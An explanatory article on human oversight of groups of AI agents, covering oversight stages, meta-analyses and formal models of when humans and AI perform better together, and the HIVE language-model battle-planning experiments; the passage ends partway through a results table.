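# Human oversight of groups of AI agents and when it adds value

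## What human oversight of a group of AI agents means

Human oversight of AI agents means that a person sets, watches, corrects, stops or checks what AI systems do when they act by themselves over many steps. Groups of agents make this harder because they split a job among themselves and exchange results faster than anyone can read them. Lawmakers already rely on human oversight, which Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk AI systems. It is much less settled what the people overseeing these systems should do and whether their oversight improves the outcome. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) point out in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that such rules assume oversight is feasible and hardly specify what it looks like in practice.

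### Agents, groups and plans

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue or answer a piece of text. It can explain how to book a train ticket, but to book one it needs a second program, called the harness. The harness writes the model's prompts, passes its commands to outside tools, feeds the results back and repeats the cycle until the task is done. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code editor, so a program that only completes a programmer's half-typed line doesn't qualify.

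*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) adds two more components, the environment in which the agent acts and the user or institution that delegates authority to it. Both matter for oversight, because a mediocre model with the passwords to a company's accounts can do more damage than a highly capable one with no access.

An agent group is several agents that work on one goal and affect each other's work. Forty copies of a model answering forty unrelated customers are not a group, since a mistake by one copy affects only one customer. Many groups have a lead agent, which divides the task and assigns the parts to helpers. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe a run in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* in which a single lead had 999 helpers. Other groups have no clear hierarchy. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*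 (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a defined request and a defined result, and that they have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals.

In a mountain rescue, for example, a coordinator looking for a hiker missing in a valley might have forty search drones, each flown by an agent, and a lead agent that directs them. The coordinator knows that the hiker set out from the lake, has a bad knee and would probably follow water downhill. She tells the lead agent to find him before dark, to search the stream beds before the ridges, and to keep every drone away from the north face, where a helicopter is working. These instructions are strategic input, which is what a person says about the goal, the priorities and the general approach. The lead agent turns them into an operational plan, which specifies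 who does what, where and in what order. For example, drone 12 searches the upper stream from the waterfall to the bridge, and drone 13 takes over when drone 12's battery runs low.

The two kinds of contribution overlap somewhat, as in "Put half the drones on the streams," but they draw on different knowledge. The coordinator knows about the knee and has searched for lost hikers before, while the lead agent can track forty positions and battery levels at once. A person may therefore be very useful in one role and get in the way in the other.

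### The scale in late 2026

People now use AI agents singly and in groups of very different sizes. Personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots read a user's messages and accounts and act on what they find there. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) recounts how Muse found that an airline credit of his was about to expire and, when he asked, contacted the airline for an extension. Coding tools also start other agents to help them. When Mollick described three teams in a few sentences, OpenAI's Codex set up thirteen agents. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and exchanged some 2.7 million messages to produce the proof that OpenAI published in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked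 by employees. Eighty percent of the delays in sessions with Anthropic's Claude models come from agents waiting for a person, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. In interviews with Anthropic's economists for *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies said that the most valuable uses often meant reorganising roles around the technology.

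*It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) argues that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents and that large swarms should be illegal. Mollick had expected that people would have to design the organisation of such groups, much as they design companies. He concluded from the 10,000-agent run that he was wrong, because OpenAI set the goals and changed direction once, and the agents largely organised the rest. Davenport and Mollick can both be right, since agents might get the work done even if, as Davenport worries, nobody can know what they are doing.

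### Four points at which a person can act

Dhanorkar and her co-authors interviewed 17 experienced software developers and found four kinds of oversight work: control in advance, planning together with the agent, monitoring in real time, and review afterwards. These four also describe oversight of agent groups in general if control in advance includes choosing the goal and strategy.

**Before the run**, a person sets the goal, the strategy and the limits, such as the coordinator's ban on the north face. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) regard setting limits as a distinct kind of control, because the person shapes the range of things the system may do rather than judging individual acts. For example, nobody can step in during the half-second when a car brakes by itself in an emergency, but somebody can adjust beforehand how readily it brakes. Baum and Laux suspect that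 this kind of control will still work for agents that act too fast and at too large a scale for people to react to them.

**Oversight of the plan** means that a person reads what the agents intend to do and changes it before they start. Co-planning is when the person and the model write or revise the plan together. In Magentic-UI, a research prototype built at Microsoft (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a lead agent presents its plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit any step, and the agents don't start until the user accepts the list. In the paper's example, an employee who wants a shuttle to work corrects the booking link and the pick-up spot at this stage. The rescue coordinator might notice that the lead agent has left a side stream until last, and move it earlier.

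**During the run**, a person can watch and step in, and an agent can hand a decision over to the person, which is called deferral. The employee interrupts the agent to pick a different seat, and later the agent calls the employee back to enter the payment details and approve the booking. Baum and Laux distinguish these two situations. The person is a gate in the payment case, because the booking can't go ahead without their approval, and a switch in the seat case, because they can redirect a process that would otherwise continue. The difference matters when the person is busy. Suppose the lead agent wants to move six drones to the east slope while the coordinator is on the radio. If the move needs her approval, the drones hover and drain their batteries while they wait. If she only has a two-minute window to object, they go when it closes, even if the move is a bad idea.

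A person checks the **finished work**. The employee traces the agent's steps to make sure it booked the right shuttle. When the lead agent reports that the valley is clear, the coordinator looks at the coverage map and a sample of the images before she calls off the search. A check can prevent a mistake only if it happens before anyone relies on the result, though one done a week later can still improve the next search.

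*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) names three roles for the human overseer. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Only the third role scales to large groups, but a person in that role learns late about harm to any particular individual.

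Some researchers reserve the word "oversight" for a narrower activity. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that, in this sense, it refers to people reducing risks while a system is running. That usage suits a regulator, but it leaves out too much for a group of agents. The coordinator's best contribution may well be what she said about the stream beds before any drone took off.

### Three things that "adds value" can mean

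The plainest meaning is a better result: the drones find the hiker sooner, or find him in more of the searches.

A second meaning is fewer or smaller harms. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) base their definition of human oversight on this in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, and judge its effectiveness by how much it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. This meaning can conflict with the first. Keeping forty drones away from the north face protects the helicopter crew but may delay the hiker's rescue by an hour. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how likely a collision is and how cold the night will be, but a score based only on search speed would reflect only the delay.

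The third is that somebody can answer for the outcome. If the hiker dies on the slope that the drones reached last, his family will want to know why, and a person must be able to give them a better answer than "the lead agent scheduled it that way". One condition for this is tracing, which means that the system's behaviour can be followed back to a person who understood it and could influence it. Putting someone's name on a form doesn't meet that condition. Gaube and colleagues warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it, and Zhu and Cai similarly argue that the presence of a takeover button doesn't prove effective control. Philosophers and lawyers call the full set of conditions meaningful human control.

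Unlike the other two, answerability can't be established by counting successes or accidents. A group of agents could find every hiker and harm nobody, yet leave no one able to explain why it searched where it did. A person's presence might therefore be worthwhile even when it neither increases successes nor reduces accidents, but anyone who defends it on that ground should say so, and should not also claim better results without evidence.

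### Better than whom?

Claims about better results need a comparison, and the obvious one, between a person with AI and the same person without it, is not enough. Let P stand for how well the person does alone, A for how well the agents do alone, and T for how well they do together. Then:

- **augmentation** means T > P: the person with AI does better than the person alone;
- **complementarity** means T > max(P, A): the person with AI does better than the better of the two alone.

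Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone call complementarity "synergy" in both *AutoAnalysis* (2026) and their review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). To see why the distinction matters, suppose each arrangement handles 100 similar searches and is scored by the number of hikers found before dark.

| Case | Coordinator alone (P) | Agents alone (A) | Together (T) | Augmentation? | Complementarity? |
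|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 80 | 70 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 50 | 80 | 85 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 50 | 30 | 45 | No | No |

The difference T − P measures what the agents add to the person, and T − A measures what the person adds to the agents. In case 1, the rescue service could truthfully announce that AI had raised its coordinator's success rate from 50 to 70, but T − A is minus ten, so keeping her involved would lose ten hikers. In case 2, T − A is plus five. In case 3, the reverse of case 1, the coordinator adds fifteen to what the agents manage alone, but she would do better without them. Complementarity requires both differences to be positive, so a study has to measure the person alone and the agents alone.

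Vaccaro and colleagues collected 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers, but only 171 came with a measurement of the AI working alone. The rest can show whether the AI helped the person, but not whether the person helped the AI.

The omission is more serious for agent groups, because a person working alone is often a very weak baseline. One coordinator can steer perhaps a few drones by hand, so almost any system with forty drones in the air will look like successful collaboration, even if her instructions made it worse. Gaube and colleagues note that human overseers can also introduce errors and biases of their own, so the accidents a person prevents have to be weighed against the ones she causes.

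Even "agents alone" have some human input, because someone always gives them a goal and usually more, such as tools, limits and a description of the situation. An experimenter therefore has to decide where the agents' own work begins. The coordinator's remark about the stream beds counts as her contribution if the baseline agents receive only the instruction "find the hiker". If their instructions already include the remark, it counts as theirs, and the same coordinator with the same drones will seem to add less.

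## When a person and an AI together do better than either alone

A person who reviews an AI's output will repair some of the wrong outputs and spoil some of the right ones. A simple model shows when the repairs outweigh the damage. It is only an illustration, and real reviewers are messier. Let

- p be the chance that the AI's output is wrong,
- d the chance that the reviewer repairs a wrong output,
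- f the chance that the reviewer spoils a right one,
- L the loss from an error, and
- c the cost of a review.

On average, a review is then worth **L[pd − (1 − p)f] − c**.

Suppose the reviewer corrects half of the wrong outputs (d = 0.5) and introduces errors into one in twenty of the right ones (f = 0.05). Each error counts as a loss of 1, and the review itself adds no loss.

| AI's error rate (p) | Errors repaired per 100 outputs | Errors added per 100 outputs | Value of one review |
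|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 15 | 3.5 | +0.115 |
| 0.09 | 4.5 | 4.55 | about 0 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 4.75 | −0.0225 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but at an error rate of 5 percent there are few errors to fix and many correct outputs to spoil. The fixes and the spoiled outputs balance when the error rate p equals f/(d + f), which is about 0.09 here. Because the same reviewer can help a system with a high error rate but harm a more accurate one, a review step that worked well with an older model needs testing again with a newer one.

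Higher stakes (a larger L) make a harmful review step more harmful, because L multiplies both the benefit of the reviewer's corrections and the damage from her mistakes. But when errors differ in size, a coordinator who stops one drone from hitting the helicopter may be worth having even if she slightly slows fifty searches. Review is also worth more when the person sees only the outputs that are likely to be wrong, because p, the chance that an output is wrong, is higher for those outputs.

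The model treats d as fixed, but d probably falls as the AI improves. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, the economist Gérard Cachon argues that employees inspect less carefully when they expect to find nothing, and that paying them enough to stay careful becomes more expensive. If d drops from 0.5 to 0.2 in the example, the break-even error rate rises from 0.09 to 0.20. According to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the same group, a rational manager might even prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. This is an argument about incentives rather than a measurement.

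*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides data for estimating d and f. It pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements on matters such as skin cancer, deepfakes and fake reviews. The AI was right 77 percent of the time. In 21 percent of all cases, the AI was right and the person had judged otherwise, and the person switched to the AI's answer in only 34 percent of these. In another 13 percent, the AI was wrong and the person had been right, and the person kept their answer in 80 percent of these. These figures give a d of about 0.45 and an f of about 0.18.

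By this rough calculation, people were right 69 percent of the time alone and about 73 percent of the time with the AI's advice. They would have done better still by accepting its answer every time, because its error rate was 0.23 and such reviewers improve on an AI's answers only when its error rate is above about 0.28. Their more common mistake was to reject good advice. In about 14 cases out of 100 they kept a wrong answer although the AI had offered the right one, and in about 3 they switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

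### What 106 experiments found

The largest body of evidence from before language models became widespread is the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and kept only those that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 measured effects.

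To pool such different measures, they converted each effect to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Person and AI together, compared with | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
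| the better of the two, when deciding | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| the better of the two, when creating | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| the better of the two, where that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| the better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, there was augmentation but no complementarity. About 85 percent of the effects came from decision tasks, which involve choosing from a fixed set of options, such as cancer or no cancer. Only 34 effects came from creative tasks, which produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. That is too few to establish a gain on creative tasks, though the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically clear. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that creative tasks divide more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks,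 the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

For anyone who oversees a strong system, the most important result is that the benefit of combining a person and an AI depended on which was better alone. The person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of cases. When the AI is better, a person who mostly sticks to their own judgement will lower the combined performance towards their own level. A person who is better than the AI can still benefit from its occasional useful correction.

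One pair of experiments in the collection shows that the AI's error rate isn't the only thing that determines whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone. The experiments used two tasks with the same design, interface and pool of participants, and the AI was right 73 percent of the time on both.

- **Fake hotel reviews:** people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, four points below the AI alone.
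- **Pictures of birds:** people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI, seventeen points above the AI alone.

Since p was 0.27 in both tasks, the difference comes entirely from d and f. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. The experiments don't test that explanation directly, but it fits the overall pattern.

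The averages are a poor guide to any particular system. In the comparison with the better of the person or the AI alone, almost 98 percent of the variation came from real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. Vaccaro and her co-authors also found signs that studies were more likely to be published if the AI had helped the person, so the +0.64 may be too high. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

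### Whether language models changed the picture

These experiments predate language-model agents, and most of them used AI that only classified or predicted. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the shortfall disappears when the analysis covers only the studies from 2022 and 2023, which was some reason to expect better results from newer systems.

AutoAnalysis, which Vaccaro and colleagues released in October 2026, covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The estimate of the shortfall is based on 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers.

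AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted the data for AutoAnalysis. When a model from another company rechecked the figures from 30 papers, it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The age of the evidence is a bigger problem than extraction errors. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the models in it are well behind those that people use now. It also pools generative AI of every kind, although editing a chatbot's answer is very different from directing a thousand agents. If the results still depend on whether the person or the AI was better alone, stronger models should make the shortfall larger in tasks where the person keeps the final say.

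Two ways of working are associated with better results, though neither has solid evidence yet. One is giving the person and the AI different parts of the task. The 2024 review had only three experiments of this kind, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance (interval −0.42 to 0.87). In AutoAnalysis, experiments with a division of labour showed greater complementarity (p-value 0.031). But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and they call this part of the work exploratory.

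The other way to improve joint performance is to let people find out whether they were right. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 review. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases without practice or feedback, so participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only ten papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answer.

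When participants saw the AI's explanations but never the correct answers, the person and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). When participants saw both, the estimate was positive but uncertain (g = 0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48), and it rested on only 24 effects. No experiment had varied whether participants saw the correct answers while keeping everything else the same, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. It is still plausible that explanations help only people who have learned which ones to believe.

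Language models can also lead people to change correct answers to wrong ones. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports the share of physicians' wrong diagnoses that the agent's suggestions corrected and the share of correct diagnoses that the suggestions overturned. Physicians sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis for the agent's wrong one.

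### Why different errors matter

Combining human and AI answers works much better when neither side has to review the other's. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written medical cases and 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had made of them on an online platform. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each to rank its five most likely diagnoses.

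They then combined the lists with a formula. A program translated each diagnosis into a standard medical vocabulary, so that two names for one disease counted as the same answer. It gave each diagnosis one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. It multiplied these points by a weight based on how accurate the list's source had been on other cases, and put the diagnosis with the most points first.

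All five models together did better than 85 percent of the physicians. Adding one physician still improved every model, even though the average physician did worse than four of the five. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, a single physician named it 30 to 38 percent of the time, and a group of five physicians did so 55 to 65 percent of the time. The models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when they were wrong, so a second model often repeated the first one's mistake, while a physician made a different one. Wrong answers were spread over many diseases, while right answers all named the same one.

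The gain may be smaller in a hospital today. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the best of them gained least from a physician's help. Zöller and colleagues add that editors picked the cases partly for their teaching value, so the gain is probably larger than it would be with ordinary patients.

Shared errors can remove most of the benefit of a group. In a cancer diagnosis experiment reported in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people without AI were right 67.8 percent of the time, and a majority vote among them was right 70.5 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have reached 75.6 percent. Copies of one language model probably share more of their errors than people do. Adding a person to a group of ten copies may therefore help more than adding an eleventh copy, even if the person is less accurate than any of the copies.

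Berger and colleagues built a procedure on this idea for the ten datasets described above. A person and the AI judge each case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The procedure beat giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. When the first person and the AI disagreed and the AI was right, the second person sided with the AI 71 percent of the time. People who received the AI's advice changed their minds about half as often.

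The procedure needed the second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, and those people rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47 percent of the time. By the same rough calculation as before, the procedure was right in about 77 percent of cases, the same as the AI alone. Keeping the judgements separate removed the harm caused by advice, but on average it added little beyond that.

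Independence also means having different information. Alex Moehring and his collaborators studied hundreds of professional radiologists and found that those with an AI tool did about as well as those without it, although the AI alone beat roughly three quarters of the radiologists. Wharton Human AI Research explains that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and overlooked that it rested largely on the same evidence as their own, so they counted that evidence twice. Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker AI, trained on information the radiologist doesn't have, could make for a better team.

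### What theory can and cannot guarantee

Three formal results make these conditions more exact. They rest on different assumptions, and they don't all use the same baseline.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, ask when a person and a machine are better than two people or two machines. That is a harder test than beating one machine, and a fitting one for agents, because a second agent is usually cheap. In their model, each judge gives every possible answer a score with some random noise, and the scores of two judges can be correlated. Let a_H and a_M be how well the person and the machine separate right answers from wrong ones, relative to the noise, and let ρ be the correlation between them. With the best possible combination of the two, the strength of each pair is

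- person and machine: √[(a_H² + a_M² − 2ρa_H a_M)/(1 − ρ²)]
- two equally good machines: a_M √[2/(1 + ρ_MM)], where ρ_MM is the correlation between the machines.

The formula for two people has the same form as the one for two machines. A pair with greater strength is more accurate, so a person and a machine are the most accurate pair when their strength is greater than that of two people or two machines.

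To test the model, Steyvers and colleagues had 145 people and five image-recognition programs label 4,800 distorted pictures. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a program, but around 0.7 between two people or two programs. Mixed pairs did best only when the person and the program had fairly similar accuracy. With the correlations used in their predictions (0.33 for a mixed pair and 0.71 for two programs), the formulas imply that a program does better with a second program than with a person once it is more than about 1.4 times as strong as the person.

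A mixed pair whose judgments are combined perfectly never does worse than the machine alone, because the square of the pair's strength also equals a_M² + (a_H − ρa_M)²/(1 − ρ²), and the second term can't be negative. But combining the judgments perfectly requires knowing how good each judge is and how their errors are correlated, and a person looking at a recommendation on a screen seldom knows either.

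Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, describe how a person has to use the AI for the combination to pay off. They divide the cases into types and assume that, within each type, the combined error lies somewhere between the person's and the algorithm's. They prove that complementarity is then impossible if either of the two is at least as good on every type, or if the person gives the algorithm the same weight on every type. Their example is a doctor and an algorithm that rate the severity of a disease, with two equally common types of patient:

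| Patients | Doctor's error | Algorithm's error | Weight on the doctor | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The doctor is worse on average but still improves the result, because she relies on herself mainly for the patients she understands better. In another of their examples, the averages and weights are the same, but the errors differ less between types. The doctor's errors are 1.00 on type 1 and 0.50 on type 2, and the algorithm's are 0.35 and 0.65. The combined error is then 0.53, which is worse than the algorithm alone. If the doctor has the same errors but gives herself a weight of 0.9 on type 1 and 0.1 on type 2, she relies on herself mainly where she is worse, and the combined error rises to 0.79, higher than either has alone.

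When the algorithm is better on average, the general condition for the pair to do better than either alone is (H − A) × E[w] < Cov(w, δ_a − δ_h). H and A are the average errors of the person and the algorithm, and E[w] is the average weight on the person. δ_a and δ_h are the algorithm's and the person's errors on a type of case, each minus its own average. Cov is the covariance, which is large when the person gets more weight where the algorithm is unusually weak. In the table, the left side is 0.125 and the right side is 0.175, so the pair's average error is 0.05 lower than the algorithm's alone.

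Although the combination does better overall, it raises the error for type 2 patients from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46. Donahue and colleagues prove that such a loss is unavoidable, since there is no complementarity if every type of case does better than it did with the person alone.

Following whichever of the person and the AI is more confident can give less accurate answers than either would give alone. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They consider yes-or-no questions and calibrated judges, meaning that of all the cases to which a judge gives a 90 percent chance of "yes", 90 percent turn out to be "yes". They prove that if a fixed rule for turning the judges' stated chances into an answer never does worse than the least accurate judge, it must in effect always follow the same judge, except when another judge is completely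 certain.

Going with whichever judge is more confident can fail, as in this invented example. A coordinator and a model look at 120 photographs and estimate the chance that each one shows a hiker's track.

| Photographs | Coordinator's estimate | Model's estimate | Photographs with a track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | 8 |

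The coordinator and the model are both perfectly calibrated. The coordinator gives 100 photographs a 90 percent chance of showing a track, and 90 of them do. The coordinator gives the other 20 a 40 percent chance, and 8 of them do. The model's totals are the same. Each alone judges 102 of the 120 photographs correctly. Following whoever is surer gets only 92 right, because the surer one is wrong whenever the two disagree. Averaging their estimates also gets 92 right. Someone who had kept a record of how often photographs with each combination of estimates had shown a track would get 118 right.

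The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that combining usually fails. Peng and colleagues name two ways around it, independent judgements and learning from past results. The diagnosis study and the re-analysis of feedback point to the same features. The exception for certainty also suggests a modest but safe role for a person, which is to change the AI's answer only when it is obviously wrong.

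### Knowledge that the AI lacks

People often respond to the discouraging averages by arguing that laboratory tasks leave out what people bring to real work. In many experiments, the person and the AI see the same picture or text, and the experimenter sets the goal in advance. The rescue coordinator knows about the hiker's knee, which isn't on any map, and she may have to change her goal if she hears that a child is missing too.

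There is evidence that a person and an AI can do better together when the person has information the AI lacks. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) trained an AI to estimate house prices from a table of figures. Participants saw its estimate and also a photograph of the house, which the AI didn't have. The participants and the AI together did better than either alone. In a second experiment, on classifying images, they again did better together, this time because of a difference in ability rather than in information.

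But people added value in the house-price experiment because they could see the photograph, and many current models could see it too. The radiologists had years of experience and still gained nothing on average from a good tool. Doing a job professionally doesn't guarantee that a person knows something the AI doesn't, or that they will use that knowledge in the right cases.

The claim about changing goals is harder to test. These experiments score every answer against a standard set in advance, so a participant who decided partway through that a different question mattered more would lose points. The reply is correct that such experiments can't detect this kind of contribution, but that isn't evidence that the contribution is large. Nor does it justify having a person approve every output, because someone who wants to change the goal only needs a way to reach the agents.

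An organisation can test how much a person's private knowledge is worth by writing it down, giving it to the agents and comparing their results with and without the person's further involvement. If that involvement no longer improves the results, the knowledge was valuable, but the person could have supplied it once, before the agents started.

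## Human strategy and machine planning in the HIVE experiments

*Harnessing Language for Coordination* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2024) tests how much a human's strategy contributes in a simulated battle. In its system, HIVE (Hybrid Intelligence for Vast Engagements), a player describes a strategy in ordinary language, and a language model turns it into orders for up to 2,000 soldiers. For comparison, the researchers also gave the model the same battles without the player's strategy. They mention disaster response and urban planning as possible uses. Four of the seven authors work for armasuisse Science and Technology, part of the Swiss defence procurement office, which funded the research.

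The soldiers in HIVE don't count as agents, because no language model controls them once the battle starts. One model writes a single plan, and each soldier then follows a short fixed program, so it can't reinterpret its orders, argue with other soldiers or report a problem. The experiments therefore test how well a person's strategic input combines with a machine's operational plan, but not how a group of agents would behave while carrying out that plan.

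### From a sentence to a plan

The game has three types of soldier. Spearmen are slow and tough, archers are fragile but can shoot 15 metres, and cavalry are fast. Archers usually beat spearmen, spearmen beat cavalry, and cavalry beat archers. Soldiers see only 15 metres ahead, on maps 100 to 300 metres wide. They can walk through forests but can't see through them, and they can see across water but can only cross it by bridge.

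The player looks at the map from above and types an instruction, such as an order to guard all the bridges. The player can also click on the map to place labelled markers and refer to them in the instruction ("go to A, then B"). Anne and colleagues leave the soldiers' health off the player's screen, because nobody could take in hundreds of health readings at once.

The model gets much more information than the player types. It receives the position and health of every soldier, the strengths of each type, the objective of the battle, and a written list of the rivers, bridges and forests with their coordinates. It must answer with a plan in a fixed format. A plan consists of numbered steps, and each step has

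- **prerequisites**, the earlier steps that must be complete before this one starts,
- an **objective**, which is either to reach a position or to eliminate certain enemies, and
- one or more **unit groups**, each with a list of soldiers, a target position and a behaviour.

In one battle, the player has 250 soldiers of each type and faces an equal army that has split up by type. The player asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find the enemy groups and to send against each one the soldiers that could exploit its weakness. Sonnet's winning plan had three steps:

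| Step | Prerequisite | Objective | Unit groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | reach position | all three types gather near the western bridge |
| 1 | step 0 | reach position | cavalry go north-west, archers south-east, spearmen north-east |
| 2 | step 1 | eliminate all enemies | cavalry attack archers, archers attack spearmen, spearmen attack cavalry |

The player never mentioned the bridge, the order of the movements or any coordinates. Sonnet worked these out. Its written explanation put two of the enemy groups in the north-east when one was in the south-east, but the coordinates in the plan were right. In another battle it wrote that there were ten bridges to defend, then correctly defended all nine. Anyone reviewing such a plan has to check the orders as well as the explanation.

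HIVE rejects a plan if the format is wrong or if it refers to soldiers or behaviours that don't exist. Otherwise it gives each soldier in the first step a target and a behaviour. After every tick of the game clock, it checks whether the current objectives have been met and, if so, starts the next step and hands out the new assignments. Soldiers without a new assignment keep the old one, and soldiers who never had one stand still. If the plan runs out before either side has won, the battle ends without a victory.

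### How a behaviour tree works

A behaviour tree is a small decision program that tells a robot or game character what to do next. At every tick, the soldier starts at the top of its tree and works through the branches in order until it finds an action it can take. There are four kinds of node:

- a **condition** checks a fact, such as whether an enemy is in sight, and succeeds or fails;
- an **action** tries to do something, such as attack, and succeeds or fails;
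- a **sequence** goes through its branches in order and stops at the first failure;
- a **fallback** goes through its branches in order and stops at the first success.

An archer's tree looks roughly like this:

- Fallback
  - Sequence
    - Condition: an enemy could reach the archer within a few ticks
    - Action: move away from the nearest enemy
  - Action: shoot the nearest enemy in range
  - Action: walk towards the target position

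Suppose a spearman is ten metres away. He is too slow to reach the archer soon, so the condition fails and the sequence stops. The fallback moves to its second branch, and the archer shoots. When the spearman is three metres away, the condition succeeds and the archer retreats. If no enemy is in sight, the first two branches fail and the archer walks towards the target.

Anne and colleagues wrote five trees by hand: attack from a distance, attack at close range, attack while advancing, go to the target without fighting, and stand still. The model chooses a tree for each group and can name the types of enemy to attack, but it can't write new trees. Using fixed trees makes the plan easier to read than program code and limits what the soldiers can do. It also lets the soldiers act without waiting for the model to approve every move. The main models typically took 4 to 13 seconds to write a plan,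 while an average battle lasted only 10 to 20 seconds, so approving each move would have been too slow to be useful.

*MinionsLLM* (2025), from another group, also uses behaviour trees to keep a language model out of the low-level control of a swarm. It adds a way to generate training data for the agents and environment the user specifies.

### Five tests and nine models

The benchmark has five tests, two of which use the same battle.

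| Test | Task | The player's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | With 500 spearmen and 500 archers, eliminate 1,000 spearmen coming from the north | Spread squads across the middle of the map and keep the archers out of close combat |
| Exploit weakness | With 250 soldiers of each type, eliminate an equal army | Find the three enemy groups and send the right type against each |
| Follow markers | Get at least one of 300 spearmen past 1,200 enemies at a bridge and on to the far side of the map | Go through four marked positions and ignore the enemies |
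| Exploit terrain | The same battle | Go from forest to forest, along a route described in words, and ignore the enemies |
| Strategize points | With 350 spearmen and 350 archers, keep 900 spearmen away from the centre of the camp | Split the army among all the bridges, with both types at each one |

While setting up the tests, Anne and colleagues found that changing a single word of the advice could change the outcome. They therefore wrote ten versions for each test, which differed in details such as "top" for "north" or "archers" for "long-range units". Nine models wrote one plan for each version, which makes 450 plans in all. These are the numbers of wins out of ten:

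| Model | Coordinate | Exploit weakness | Follow markers | Exploit terrain | Strategize points | Total (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| o1-mini | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
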